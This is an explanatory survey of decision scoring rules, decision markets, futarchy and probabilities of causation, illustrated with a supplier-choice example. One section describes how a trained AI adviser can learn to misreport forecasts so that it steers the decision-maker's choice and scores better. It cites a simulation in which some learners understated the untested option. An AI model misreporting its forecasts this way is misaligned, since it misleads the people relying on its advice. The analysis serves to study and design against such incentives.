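Forecasts can help with practical choices when someone has already listed the options. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, studied how AI developers who train several versions of a model could decide which ones to stop early. They showed language models the first 20% of each training run, along with its settings and code, and asked how it would end. In a pilot study, they used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to pick one run to continue from each group. The chosen runs ended very close to the best in their groups, and this method used at least a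 third less computing than the simpler approach of keeping the current leaders. The researchers could check the choices because all the runs, including the rejected ones, had already finished.

Results are worse when an agent has to decide for itself how to use a forecast. *Forecast Workflow Bench* (2026) gave agents access to specialised forecasting models. None of the locally run agents made significantly better decisions with them, and two did significantly worse on a score that included the cost of the forecasts. When the researchers told OpenAI's Astra to take that cost into account, it spent 98.5% less on forecasts and its decision losses rose by only 1.6%, so most of the forecasts it had been buying barely improved its decisions.

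One reason is that a decision also depends on what each result is worth. Suppose supplier A costs £500 more than supplier B and delivers on time 80% of the time, compared with 70% for B. If a late delivery costs £10,000, A's extra reliability is worth £1,000 and the firm should choose A. If a late delivery costs £3,000, it is worth only £300 and the firm should choose B. Training a forecaster to give 80% and 70% instead of 95% and 90% helps with this calculation, but it won't change which supplier it rates as more reliable.

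Small language models often choose the wrong action given their own probabilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six models cases such as a student who might drop out. If unneeded support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, a college should offer support whenever the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Their probabilities also shifted when the researchers mentioned the costs, although the evidence about the student was the same. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found similar inconsistencies, which were smallest in the strongest model.

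Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on the decision step itself, using each model's own probabilities and the choices that followed from them. After this training, the larger models, when reasoning in writing, made the wrong choice in fewer than 2% of cases if the costs came in a familiar form, and more often if the form was new. The training used no outcomes. It made the models' choices consistent with their beliefs, but a model with a badly wrong belief would consistently make bad choices.

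A forecaster may also never consider the best option. A forecasting question names the event in advance, whereas an adviser has to notice that the firm could split the order between A and B, or postpone it. Training on the Brier score alone can discourage a model from naming a possibility at all. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model had to supply its own answer to each question and state its confidence. With only a Brier reward, it answered "Unknown" in about 40% of attempts, because a correct guess made with low confidence received very little reward. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4%.

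Finally, an accurate forecast can mislead about what an action would change. If a firm's buyers phone a supplier every day when they are worried about an order, the firm's records may show that orders with daily calls are late more often. A forecaster that learns this pattern will predict deliveries well. But if the adviser concludes that the firm should stop phoning, more orders may arrive late. The adviser needs separate forecasts of what will happen with and without the calls, but the firm will only do one or the other for any given order.

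## Can predictions about each option be scored when only one is tried?

A firm choosing between suppliers A and B might ask an adviser how likely each is to deliver on time if it gets the order. If the firm orders from A, it can score the forecast for A but can never score the one for B. If the firm chooses by comparing the forecasts, the adviser also influences which one gets scored. Ordinary scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect what the scorer observes, so in this case they can reward the adviser for giving dishonest forecasts.

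### Talking down the alternative

Suppose the firm always uses the supplier with the highest forecast, and the adviser receives the Brier penalty for that supplier's delivery. Supplier A is on time 80% of the time, and a third supplier, C, only 10%. If the adviser is honest, the firm uses A and the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. But C is easier to predict, with an expected penalty of only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The adviser therefore does better by reporting the true 10% for C but only 5% for A. The firm then uses C, which is nearly always late, and never tests the false forecast for A.

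Oesterheld and Conitzer give an extreme case in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The best option has many equally likely results, and another option is certain to end badly. An adviser rewarded according to the Brier score prefers the option that is certain to end badly. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a similar preference for less variable options under a logarithmic score.

Markets have this problem too. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which traders bet on the result of each option, the decision-maker uses the prices to choose, and the organiser cancels all bets on the options not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can profit from lying. In its example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, depending on which the market rates as more likely to make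 a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. Traders earn the amount by which they improve the score of the chosen option's forecast. If this trader only lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they haven't improved wind's forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the trader expects to earn 2/9, because the company chooses solar, which the trader believes is the worse investment.

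A trader can also gain by overstating an option's prospects. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm, who first analysed these incentives. Applied to suppliers, the market puts A at 0.8 and B at 0.3, and a trader believes the true figures are 0.8 and 0.75. Raising B to 0.75 earns the trader nothing, because the firm still uses A. Raising it to 0.81 makes the firm use B, and the trader expects to gain about 0.20 for replacing a very bad forecast with a slightly exaggerated one. The trader loses nothing if the firm ends up using A, and later traders with the same beliefs have no reason to correct the exaggeration.

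### Why a better formula is not enough

No scoring formula can guarantee honest forecasts for every option if the firm always takes the one with the best forecast. Suppose two advisers both put A's rate at 0.8, but one believes B's rate is 0.7 and the other believes it is 0.5. If they report honestly, the firm uses A in either case, so the score depends only on the report and A's delivery. Because the advisers agree about A, they expect the same score for any given report that leads the firm to A. If reporting 0.7 for B gave the first adviser a higher expected score than reporting 0.5, it would do the same for the second, who would then do better by lying. Chen and Kash prove a more general version of this result.

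Chen and colleagues show that honesty is possible if the firm gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the score by that chance:

score = s(p, y) / φ

Here p is the forecast for the option chosen, y is its result, s is an ordinary proper score such as the Brier score, and φ is the probability with which the firm chose that option. Inverse propensity weighting uses the same division. An option with a 10% chance of being chosen is scored only a tenth of the time, so its score is multiplied by ten. The adviser's expected score is therefore the same as if the firm had tried every option, and the adviser gains nothing by steering the choice. The adviser who reported 5% for A to get C chosen would now expect an extra penalty of (0.80 − 0.05)², or 0.56.

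Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions they know are unlikely to count. They have reason to work on every question if each one might be marked and those less likely to be marked carry proportionately more weight.

In a market, besides choosing at random, the score must be divided by the option's final chance of being chosen, after all the trading. Chen and Kash give an example in which the score instead uses the chances implied by each trader's own forecast. The market has the correct prices, 0.8 and 0.7, but a trader who agrees with them still does best by moving both to 0.75, which removes the difference the decision-maker needs to see.

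### What random choice costs

Sending a random 10% of orders to B instead of A causes one extra late delivery per hundred orders, and sending 1% causes one per thousand. The firm can make this loss as small as it likes by sending fewer orders to B, but the scores then become more extreme. If B has a 1% chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by 100. So if the adviser gives B a 0.7 chance of delivering on time and an order randomly sent to B arrives late, the penalty is 49 instead of 0.49. The forecast for B doesn't affect the score the 99% of the time that the order goes to A.

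Few advisers could pay a penalty that large. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, avoid this by having traders buy securities in advance. If B has a 1% chance of being chosen, a security on B pays $100 when the firm uses B and the goods arrive on time, and nothing otherwise. A trader who believes B's rate is 0.7 values it at 0.01 × 0.7 × $100, or 70 cents, so the price can still be read as a probability. A buyer can lose no more than the purchase price, but the organiser must be able to pay $100 on each security.

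The firm also has to keep its promise to use B when the random draw selects it, even if the forecasts it paid for favour A. Chen and colleagues accept that this promise may not be credible. Advisers don't need to know the exact chances, but they must believe that every option has some chance of being chosen. A company could easily convince them of this for packaging orders, but a board would find it harder to convince them that it would reject a merger it wanted because a hundred-sided die came up 1.

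### Paying for the recommendation instead

A firm that only wants to know which supplier to use can avoid choosing at random by giving the adviser a share of the result. If the adviser receives £10 for an on-time delivery, recommending A earns the adviser £8 on average and recommending B earns £7. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every scoring rule that reliably produces honest recommendations amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project.

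The firm can also learn how well the adviser expects the recommended option to do by selling shares that pay £1 for an on-time delivery, one at each price from 1p to 99p. An adviser who recommends A and believes its on-time rate is 0.8 will buy only the shares that cost less than 80p. A scoring rule by Othman and Sandholm, which Chen and Kash generalise, has the same effect. It is equivalent to awarding 1 point for an on-time delivery and subtracting the Brier penalty. If the recommended supplier's true rate is q, an honest adviser expects a score of q − q(1 − q) = q², which is 0.64 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.01 for C. The adviser therefore no longer does best by recommending C, whose failure is easy to predict.

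The firm gives up a lot of information in return. As long as the firm still uses A, the adviser gets the same score whether they put B at 0.7 or 0.1. The firm therefore can't rely on the forecasts to work out how much it would lose by switching to B, which it would need to know if A raised its prices. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, if the recommendation is to stay honest, the firm can strictly reward the adviser for revealing only one thing about the chosen option, its expected value. If the firm also paid for correctly stating the chance of a delay of more than a week, for example, the adviser would have a reason to recommend suppliers whose long delays are easy to predict. With several advisers, the firm must also prevent them from betting against the project, since an adviser who profits from failure has a reason to recommend an option that is likely to fail.

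*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes another remedy, in which two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total score, so one's gain is another's loss. The decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each option and takes the option that looks best. If one forecaster makes an option look worse than it is, a rival can gain by giving the true figure, and in equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best option without randomising. This guarantee, too, covers only the forecast for the option taken. Competition also can't correct a mistake that all the forecasters share.

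*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers advisers who care which option the decision-maker takes. In its example, a mayor asks for a weather forecast before booking either a park or a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can keep the forecast honest by paying the forecaster enough to offset the benefit lost when the event goes to the park. To do this, the mayor must know how much the forecaster stands to gain. Boutilier also shows how to limit the damage when the mayor knows this only roughly. The mayor has another advantage over the firm, because the weather shows whether the forecast was right whichever venue is booked.

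*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) applies the same idea to recommendations, scoring them against an outside event that does not depend on whether anyone follows the advice. If the firm knew exactly how each supplier performs when a port is open and when it is closed, it could use B and still score a recommendation of A by checking whether the port was closed. But those figures are also claims about what each supplier would do, so the same difficulty now applies to the firm's model of its suppliers instead of the adviser's forecasts.

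### The dispute over futarchy

*Futarchy* is Hanson's name for government by decision markets. Voters or their representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected higher welfare with it than without it. Critics object that even if traders bet honestly, a conditional price estimates welfare in the cases where the government adopts a policy, which may differ from the welfare that adopting it would cause.

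The supplier log is an example of this. A was better than B at both kinds of order, but the buyer sent A more of the hard ones, so A's raw on-time rate was 70% and B's was 71%. If traders know the buyer's habits but not whether the next order is hard, they should price "on time if the firm uses A" at 70 cents and "on time if the firm uses B" at 71 cents. Both prices are accurate, but a firm that used them to choose would pick B, the worse supplier.

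*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the blogger Anders_H, used an imaginary election to show how a market's predictions can mislead voters about the effect of their choice. Traders gave a nuclear attack a 1/3 chance if one candidate won and a 1/4 chance if the other did, although the choice of candidate had no effect on the risk, which was 2/7 either way. The estimates differed because a rebellion abroad affected both the election and the risk of war. The post proposed that the government bind itself to follow the market whatever happened, so that nothing else could influence the choice.

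The blogger Dynomight has since argued that this is not enough, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance), and the organiser reveals which a day before trading closes. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Before the reveal, a contract on B is worth almost $1, because if B always lands heads, the organiser will flip it and pay out, and if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. A decision-maker who read the early prices as forecasts would think B much better than A, when it is slightly worse. The error could be far larger, because the price of B would still be close to $1 if it had only a 10% chance of being the heads coin.

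*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, turned the example into a real market. Traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were sensible by the time the market closed.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that decision-market prices can be badly biased, but attributes the bias to decisions based on information that arrives after traders set the price. He suggests letting people with the decision-maker's information trade, so that the price already includes it, and announcing the timing just before deciding, so that traders needn't worry about later news. He also suggests making some decisions at random.

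Dynomight's second version makes the timing unpredictable. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the organiser reveals B's type. The price of B should then stay at about 74 cents until one of these happens, so if the market closes first, the organiser flips the worse coin. In response, Hanson proposes holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option beside A and B. The value of learning more about B then raises the price of waiting instead of inflating the price of B.

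Random choice helps much less if the bets settle in the usual way. Suppose that in the first version the organiser has a 5% chance of flipping the lower-priced coin. Buyers of B now risk losing their money if it is the tails coin, but the early price falls only to

(0.59 × 0.95) / (0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05) = 0.96.

If the organiser divides each trader's gain or loss by the final chance of the flip that took place, as Chen and colleagues require, the 0.95 and 0.05 cancel and the price returns to 59 cents. Settling bets only when a fair random draw made the choice has the same effect. However, if the draw makes the choice only 1% of the time, a trader who notices that a price is wrong by 5 cents gains on average only 0.05 cents per contract, and the trader's money is tied up until the market closes. One proposal is to run a hundred markets and announce that a random one will settle, so that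 traders can use the same money in all of them.

Critics and defenders agree that a conditional price can differ from an option's effect, that the coin prices are biased, and that choosing at random, with suitable scoring, removes the bias. They disagree about what happens when the market alone decides and no public news arrives before the close. Critics say that traders would still bid more than they believe an option is worth, because they expect it to win only if better-informed traders support it. Defenders reply that this reasoning fails for the trader whose own bid puts the option in first place, because that trader can't count on a refund or treat the result as evidence of what others know. This argument is convincing for a trader who knows that nobody else will bid afterwards, but it is less clear that it rules out overpricing earlier, when many people with different information are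 still trading.

The rest of the dispute is about how far off the prices would be. That depends on how much decision-makers know that traders don't, how often news arrives between the last trade and the decision, and whether officials would let insiders trade. The Manifold market can't settle how large the error would usually be, because its designer built in a large effect. A city choosing between two bus timetables may learn almost nothing important in the hour before it decides. A government considering a bank rescue may have confidential figures that would move every price, and traders would learn from a rescue how bad those figures were.

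### Training an adviser on conditional forecasts

An AI system doesn't have to understand these incentives to respond to them, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated this with a decision-maker who had to pick one of two urns and wanted a "red" one. Two-thirds of the balls in a red urn were red, compared with one-third in a blue urn. Simple learning programs received the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns, reported a probability for each urn, and adjusted their reports using a policy gradient method.

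The programs learned to report accurate probabilities when the decision-maker took the favourite urn 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time, and divided each score by the chance of the choice that produced it. Groups of 3 to 15 programs that were shown one ball each did about as well as a single program that was shown all the balls. Because of the random choices, the decision-maker found somewhat fewer red urns than a perfect forecaster would have.

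When the decision-maker always chose the urn with the higher forecast, most programs trained alone still became accurate, even though misreporting would have scored better. Others learned to report accurately on the urn their ball came from and understate the other, but only when the ball was red. After a blue ball, a program would have to understate the other urn much more to change the choice, and a smaller understatement only lowers the score, so gradual learning did not find this strategy. Accurate reports under a faulty score are therefore weak evidence that the score is safe, because a learner that explores more widely might find the strategy these programs missed. When three programs reported in turn, the first exaggerated both urns and the others corrected it, so the final forecasts were accurate, but the first program received most of the reward.

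A developer can avoid rewarding the adviser for steering the firm's choice by treating that choice as fixed and correcting only the forecast for the supplier the firm used. But the forecast for B then gets no correction while the firm uses A. If the adviser starts with a forecast of 0.5 for B when the true rate is 0.7, it can honestly keep making that forecast indefinitely.

Random choice supplies the missing corrections, but slowly. Distinguishing a forecast of 0.5 from one of 0.7 takes about 84 deliveries from B, as many as distinguishing 0.7 from 0.9. If the firm uses B at random for 10% of orders and divides B's scores by that probability, it needs about 880 orders. At 1%, it needs about 8,800. Developers often cap very large weights to keep training stable, which brings back some of the original problem. If B has a 1% chance of being chosen, its scores should have a weight of 100. Capping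 the weight at 10 reduces the expected penalty for reporting 0.5 from 0.04 to 0.004, and the adviser can again gain by steering the firm towards predictable suppliers.

Rewarding only the recommendation avoids these large weights, but it leads back to ordinary reinforcement learning. An adviser rewarded with a share of the result is a learner whose reward is the outcome, and it needs as many orders as any other such learner to tell A from B. A developer could instead train the adviser's conditional forecasts on small orders, where choosing at random does little harm, and then use it for large decisions that nobody would randomise. The scores on small orders would show whether its forecasts for both suppliers were accurate there, but not whether it also forecasts accurately for a merger, where the option the board rejects has no chance of being tested.

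## Does judging a decision require knowing what the other option would have done?

A firm that assigns enough orders at random can learn both suppliers' on-time rates as precisely as it likes. Suppose it learns that the rates are exactly 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. If an order then goes to A and arrives on time, the firm still can't tell whether B would have been late. Researchers disagree about whether a decision-maker needs to know this, and much of the disagreement is about whether losses from a choice should count for more than gains.

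### Two worlds with the same data

Every order is one of four types: on time with either supplier, on time only with A, on time only with B, or late with either. Let g be the share of orders that are on time only with A. The two rates then fix the other shares:

- on time with either supplier: 0.8 − g
- on time only with B: 0.7 − (0.8 − g) = g − 0.1
- late with either supplier: 1 − 0.8 − (g − 0.1) = 0.3 − g

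None of these can be negative, so g lies between 0.1 and 0.3. For any two rates a and b, the lower limit is the larger of a − b and zero, and the upper limit is the smaller of a and 1 − b. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, derived sharp bounds of this kind, meaning bounds that cannot be narrowed using the same data without further assumptions.

The two extremes look like this for 100 orders:

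| Type of order | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| On time with either supplier | 70 | 50 |
| On time only with A | 10 | 30 |
| On time only with B | 0 | 20 |
| Late with either supplier | 20 | 0 |

In World 1, customs delays hold up 20 orders whoever carries them, and another 10 need a refrigerated lorry that only supplier A owns. In World 2, A is always late to 20 addresses in the north, and supplier B is always late to 30 in the south. In either world, A would deliver 80 orders on time and B would deliver 70. If the firm doesn't record what makes the orders different, no experiment can distinguish the two worlds, because each order goes to only one supplier. Randomly assigning orders removes the uncertainty about average results that Manski bounds describe, but it doesn't reveal how many orders would have turned out differently with the other supplier.

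Tian and Pearl's bounds cover three quantities:

- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is g itself, the chance that an order would be on time with A and late with B.
- The *probability of necessity* applies to an order that A delivered on time. It is the chance that B would have been late, which is g/0.8, or between 12.5% and 37.5%.
- The *probability of sufficiency* applies to an order that B delivered late. It is the chance that A would have been on time, which is g/0.3, or between 33% and 100%. The firm's simulator put this at 0.68 in a same-luck replay, but only because of what it assumed about ports and roads.

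The range is widest when the better choice turns out badly. If A delivers late, the chance that B would have been on time is (g − 0.1)/0.2. This can be anything from 0% (World 1) to 100% (World 2), and even a perfect experiment could not narrow that range.

### What narrows the range

The firm can get a single figure by assuming *monotonicity*, which here means that A is never late with an order that B would have delivered on time. This rules out the "only with B" type, so g is 0.1 and 12.5% of A's on-time deliveries depended on the choice. The assumption is strong, because a single breakdown of A's lorry on a day when B's was running would violate it. The firm could refute monotonicity by finding a kind of order that B delivers more reliably, but no experiment could confirm it.

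Recording more about each order sometimes helps. Suppose again that half the orders are easy, with on-time rates of 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, and half are hard, with rates of 0.6 and 0.5. On easy orders g is exactly 0.1, because A's result is certain. On hard orders it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The average still lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the overall range is no narrower, but the firm can say more about a particular order. If A delivered an easy order on time, there is a 10% chance that B would have been late. For a hard order, the chance is between 17% and 83%. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, show when a recorded feature also narrows the overall range. This happens, for example, when A is better in one group and B in another, as the firm would find in World 2 if it recorded the region.

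People's free choices can serve as a feature of this kind. Suppose that before the experiment, the firm's buyers sent half of the orders to each supplier, and each supplier delivered 90% of its half on time. The experiment puts B's rate at 70% for all orders. If B delivers 90% on time among the orders buyers would send to it, it must deliver only 50% on time among the rest. By the same reasoning, A delivers 90% on time among the orders buyers would send to A and 70% among the others. So g is between 0.4 and 0.5 for the orders buyers would send to A and between 0 and 0.1 for those they would send to B. Overall, it is between 0.2 and 0.3, which rules out World 1. If a buyer chose A for an order that arrived on time, the chance that B would have been late is between 44% and 56%. This is higher than for orders assigned at random, because buyers tended to choose A for orders that A would deliver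 on time and B would deliver late.

The calculation requires the experiment and the buyers' records to cover the same kinds of orders and the same buying habits. Dawid and Senn think such a match is very unlikely in medicine. They cite the TARGET study, which compared lumiracoxib with naproxen in some centres and with ibuprofen in others. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed from the start. Even among patients who took lumiracoxib, results differed between the two parts.

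Both worlds also rest on the assumption that each order has a fixed result with each supplier. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) instead let hidden causes determine only each supplier's probability of being on time. Once those causes are fixed, the two suppliers' results are independent. If there were no hidden causes, B would have been late with exactly 30% of the orders that A delivered on time. With hidden causes of unknown strength, that share could again be anywhere from 12.5% to 37.5%.

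These models don't narrow the range by themselves, but they make milder assumptions possible. One is *stochastic monotonicity*, under which A's probability of being on time is at least as high as B's whatever the hidden causes are. A can still be unlucky with an order that B would have delivered. The upper limit for g falls from 0.30 to 0.256. At this limit, 10% of orders are on time only with A, and the other 90% arrive on time with probability 7/9 whichever supplier carries them, so that

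g = 0.1 + 0.9 × 7/9 × 2/9 ≈ 0.256.

The firm's simulator satisfies this assumption, because A was more reliable than B whether the port was open or closed.

Another option is to assume a *margin condition*, meaning that no combination of hidden causes makes a result certain. If every order has a 5% to 95% chance of being on time with each supplier, g lies between 0.14 and 0.28.

| What the firm knows or assumes | On time only with A (g) | A's on-time orders that B would have delivered late |
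|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.10 to 0.30 | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| Monotonicity | 0.10 | 12.5% |
| Buyers' free choices | 0.20 to 0.30 | 25% to 37.5% |
| Stochastic monotonicity | 0.10 to 0.256 | 12.5% to 32% |
| 5% margin | 0.14 to 0.28 | 18% to 35% |
| No hidden causes | 0.24 | 30% |

Watson and Beckers tested the margin condition on a model of education and income, after hiding people's ages. The correct margin, about 12%, made the ranges roughly 80% narrower, but they knew it only because they had built the model. They warn that a margin set too high can produce a range that excludes the truth, and that the data rule out only some of the wrong values. They also consider the 12% optimistic, since real hidden causes are more complex than a single split by age. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes another way to narrow the ranges, using partial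 knowledge of the causal structure.

### Whether the choice depends on who is helped or harmed

In World 1, switching every order from B to A would rescue 10 orders in 100 and spoil none. In World 2, it would rescue 30 and spoil 20. Either way, the firm gains 10 on-time deliveries per 100 orders. If it gives rescued and spoiled orders equal weight, it needs only the two on-time rates to decide. If it counts each spoiled order twice, it should switch in World 1 and keep B in World 2.

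Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl have argued that doctors should care about this difference. As Dawid and Senn describe their view, doctors should ideally treat the patients who would recover only if treated. Since no one can identify those patients in advance, doctors should consider the *probability of benefit* and the *probability of harm*. In one of Mueller and Pearl's hypothetical trials, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it, among both men and women. When they add data on patients who chose for themselves whether to be treated, they find that treatment would help 28% of women and harm none, but would help 49% of men and harm 21%.

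Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They consider a doctor who takes "first, do no harm" to mean treating only when benefit is more than three times as likely as harm. This doctor would not treat the men, so 21% of them would recover instead of 49%. Choosing the treatment with the higher expected recovery rate produces the most recoveries possible with the available information, so a rule that chooses differently must produce fewer.

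Dawid and Senn also argue that potential outcomes add nothing useful before the decision. If a doctor doesn't know some relevant fact about a patient, averaging over its possible values only gives back the overall recovery rates. A patient's pair of potential outcomes is a fact of this kind, and nobody ever learns it. They doubt that such pairs exist unless the universe is completely deterministic.

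Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish two meanings of harm. *Counterfactual harm* occurs when a patient receives a treatment and would have done better without it. *Interventionist harm* occurs when a patient receives a treatment with a worse expected result, given what is known about that patient. They say they promote neither approach, but point out that policies designed to limit counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths. No one can directly observe whether such a policy achieved its aim, because patients almost never learn what the other treatment would have done.

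Mueller and Pearl replied that comparing expected results would miss the harm to men. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) answer that this was an unfair comparison of the two methods, because only the counterfactual analysis used the data on patients' own choices. Those data show that men who would refuse treatment never recover if they get it, while 70% of them recover without it. Comparing expected results within that group reveals the harm and who suffers it. Among men who would choose treatment, 70% recover with it and none without it. If a doctor asked each man what he would choose and followed his answer, 70% of the men would recover.

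Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this agreement is general. If experimental and observational data come from comparable people, the data establish counterfactual harm exactly when they show a worse average result in at least one of the groups defined by what people would have chosen. In the supplier example, the buyers' records imply that at least 10% of orders would be on time only with B. They also show that, among the orders buyers would send to B, 90% would be on time with B and only 70% with A. The firm would get 90% of its orders on time if it followed its buyers' judgement, compared with 80% if it always used A.

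This proof covers whether the data establish that harm occurs, which is a narrower question than whether the two approaches recommend the same choice. A firm in World 2 with no buyers' records would see no sign of harm but would still have to decide how much to worry about harm it can't rule out.

Critics see that uncertainty as a further reason to abandon counterfactual rules, but Watson and Beckers show that a rule can give a clear answer without an exact figure for harm. If the recovery rate is 49% with treatment and 21% without, a doctor who requires the benefit to be more than three times the harm should treat whenever the harm is below 14%. In one of Dawid and Senn's own examples, the harm is between 0% and 12%, so the doctor should treat. In another, it could be as high as 16%, so the rule gives no clear answer unless stochastic monotonicity holds, which lowers the upper limit to 11.5%.

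For the supplier order, the experiment is consistent with a switch from B to A spoiling up to 20% of orders. The firm can safely switch if it counts a spoiled order at most 1.5 times as heavily as a rescued one, or at most 1.64 times under stochastic monotonicity. Above that limit, the best choice depends on the true share of orders that switching would spoil.

### Is it coherent to weigh harm more heavily?

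Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil used Russian roulette to argue that weighting lives saved and lives lost unequally can lead to absurd choices. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two results are independent, the probability that the safer gun spares a player the other would have killed is 6/7 × 1/6 = 6/42. The probability of the reverse is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If lives saved by the safer gun count half as much as lives lost to it, the comparison becomes 3/42 against 5/42, which favors the more dangerous gun.

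Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that rejecting the option with the better average result can look reasonable in another setting with the same numbers. Suppose 83% of defendants would avoid a new arrest before trial if released, and 86% would do so if the judge imposed cash bail, which can lead to detention. If each defendant's outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably refuse to harm that many people for such a small average gain.

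The judge could also reach this decision without counterfactuals, by subtracting a fixed amount each time the court imposes bail. The two approaches differ if the judge would accept bail that prevented new arrests for 2.4% of defendants and caused none. The average gain and the number of people on bail are the same in both cases. A judge who treats the cases differently cares about the joint distribution of potential outcomes, meaning how often each pair of results occurs. But court records and experiments might never show which case is real.

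A different problem arises with three or more options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three hypothetical approaches to latent tuberculosis. They rank the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

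Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and between 1/2 and 2/3 do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switches when at least as many patients gain as lose would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

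The circle arises because the rule counts how many patients do better, not how much better they do, so escaping death counts the same as avoiding side effects. If the doctor instead gives each result a value and compares averages, the treatments always have a consistent order, though the order depends on the values. Sawant and Stensrud built the example to produce a circle, and a circle can't occur when there are only two possible results and gains and losses have equal weight.

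Koch and colleagues defend counterfactual preferences against the charge of incoherence by proving that they can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice, which rule out circular preferences. The proof applies to preferences about complete descriptions of what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Choosing strong antibiotics over nothing is then a different situation from choosing them over weak antibiotics, so the preferences don't form a circle. A doctor choosing among all three options can compare them at once and rank them consistently, although adding a fourth treatment might change the ranking. The proof shows that a person can hold such preferences consistently, but it gives no reason to hold them and doesn't supply the missing data on what the other option would have done.

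Koch and colleagues also show that the counterfactual preferences an experiment can evaluate are the *additive* ones, which score each option's result separately and add the scores, so it doesn't matter which results occur together. With only two options, an additive preference always recommends the same choice as some ordinary preference that ignores counterfactuals. A firm choosing between A and B therefore has a reason to think about g only if its preferences depend on which results occur together, and then the experiment gives it only a range. With three or more options, additive preferences can recommend choices that no ordinary preference would.

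Researchers are nevertheless building counterfactual harm into automated decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) uses counterfactual utilities to evaluate and improve a risk assessment instrument. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a *harm rate*, the proportion of people in a given situation who would do worse under one action than under another, and uses it to avoid overly aggressive policies. For a switch from B to A, the harm rate is the share of orders that are on time only with B. A learner that sees only deliveries could place this rate between 0 and 0.2, and would need further assumptions to narrow the range.

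### Three questions about one late delivery

Suppose an adviser chooses B, the goods arrive late, and the firm loses a contract. If on-time delivery is all that matters, the two options' on-time rates are enough to show that the choice was not a good one.

Whether the choice caused the loss is a separate question, which depends on the chance that A would have delivered this order on time. The experiment shows only that this chance is between 33% and 100%. Judea Pearl notes in an earlier article, also called *Probabilities of causation* (1999), that courts commonly ask whether the defendant's action more probably than not caused the damage. The adviser would win if the chance is 33%, as it is under monotonicity, and lose if it is 68%, as it is in the simulator. Both figures fit the experiment, so the verdict would depend on an assumption about the suppliers that the firm can't test with more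 deliveries.

Sometimes the rates alone are enough. If A's on-time rate were 0.95 instead of 0.8, A would have delivered on time at least 83% of the orders that B delivered late, whatever the joint distribution. Sarvet and Stensrud describe a reading of American malpractice law that is stricter still, under which a doctor is liable only if the patient was certain to die with the treatment and certain to live without it. Survival rates of 0 with the treatment and 1 without it would establish this, and no counterfactuals would be needed.

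Whether the adviser is to blame is a third question, and neither of the other two answers settles it alone. An adviser who ignored the rates can fairly be called careless, whatever A would have done. Blaming the adviser for the lost contract also requires evidence that A would have saved it. If the adviser had chosen B because A's drivers were about to strike, the adviser would not have been careless and so would not be to blame, even if the strike was called off and A would have delivered on time.

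## Which errors leave no trace in outcomes?

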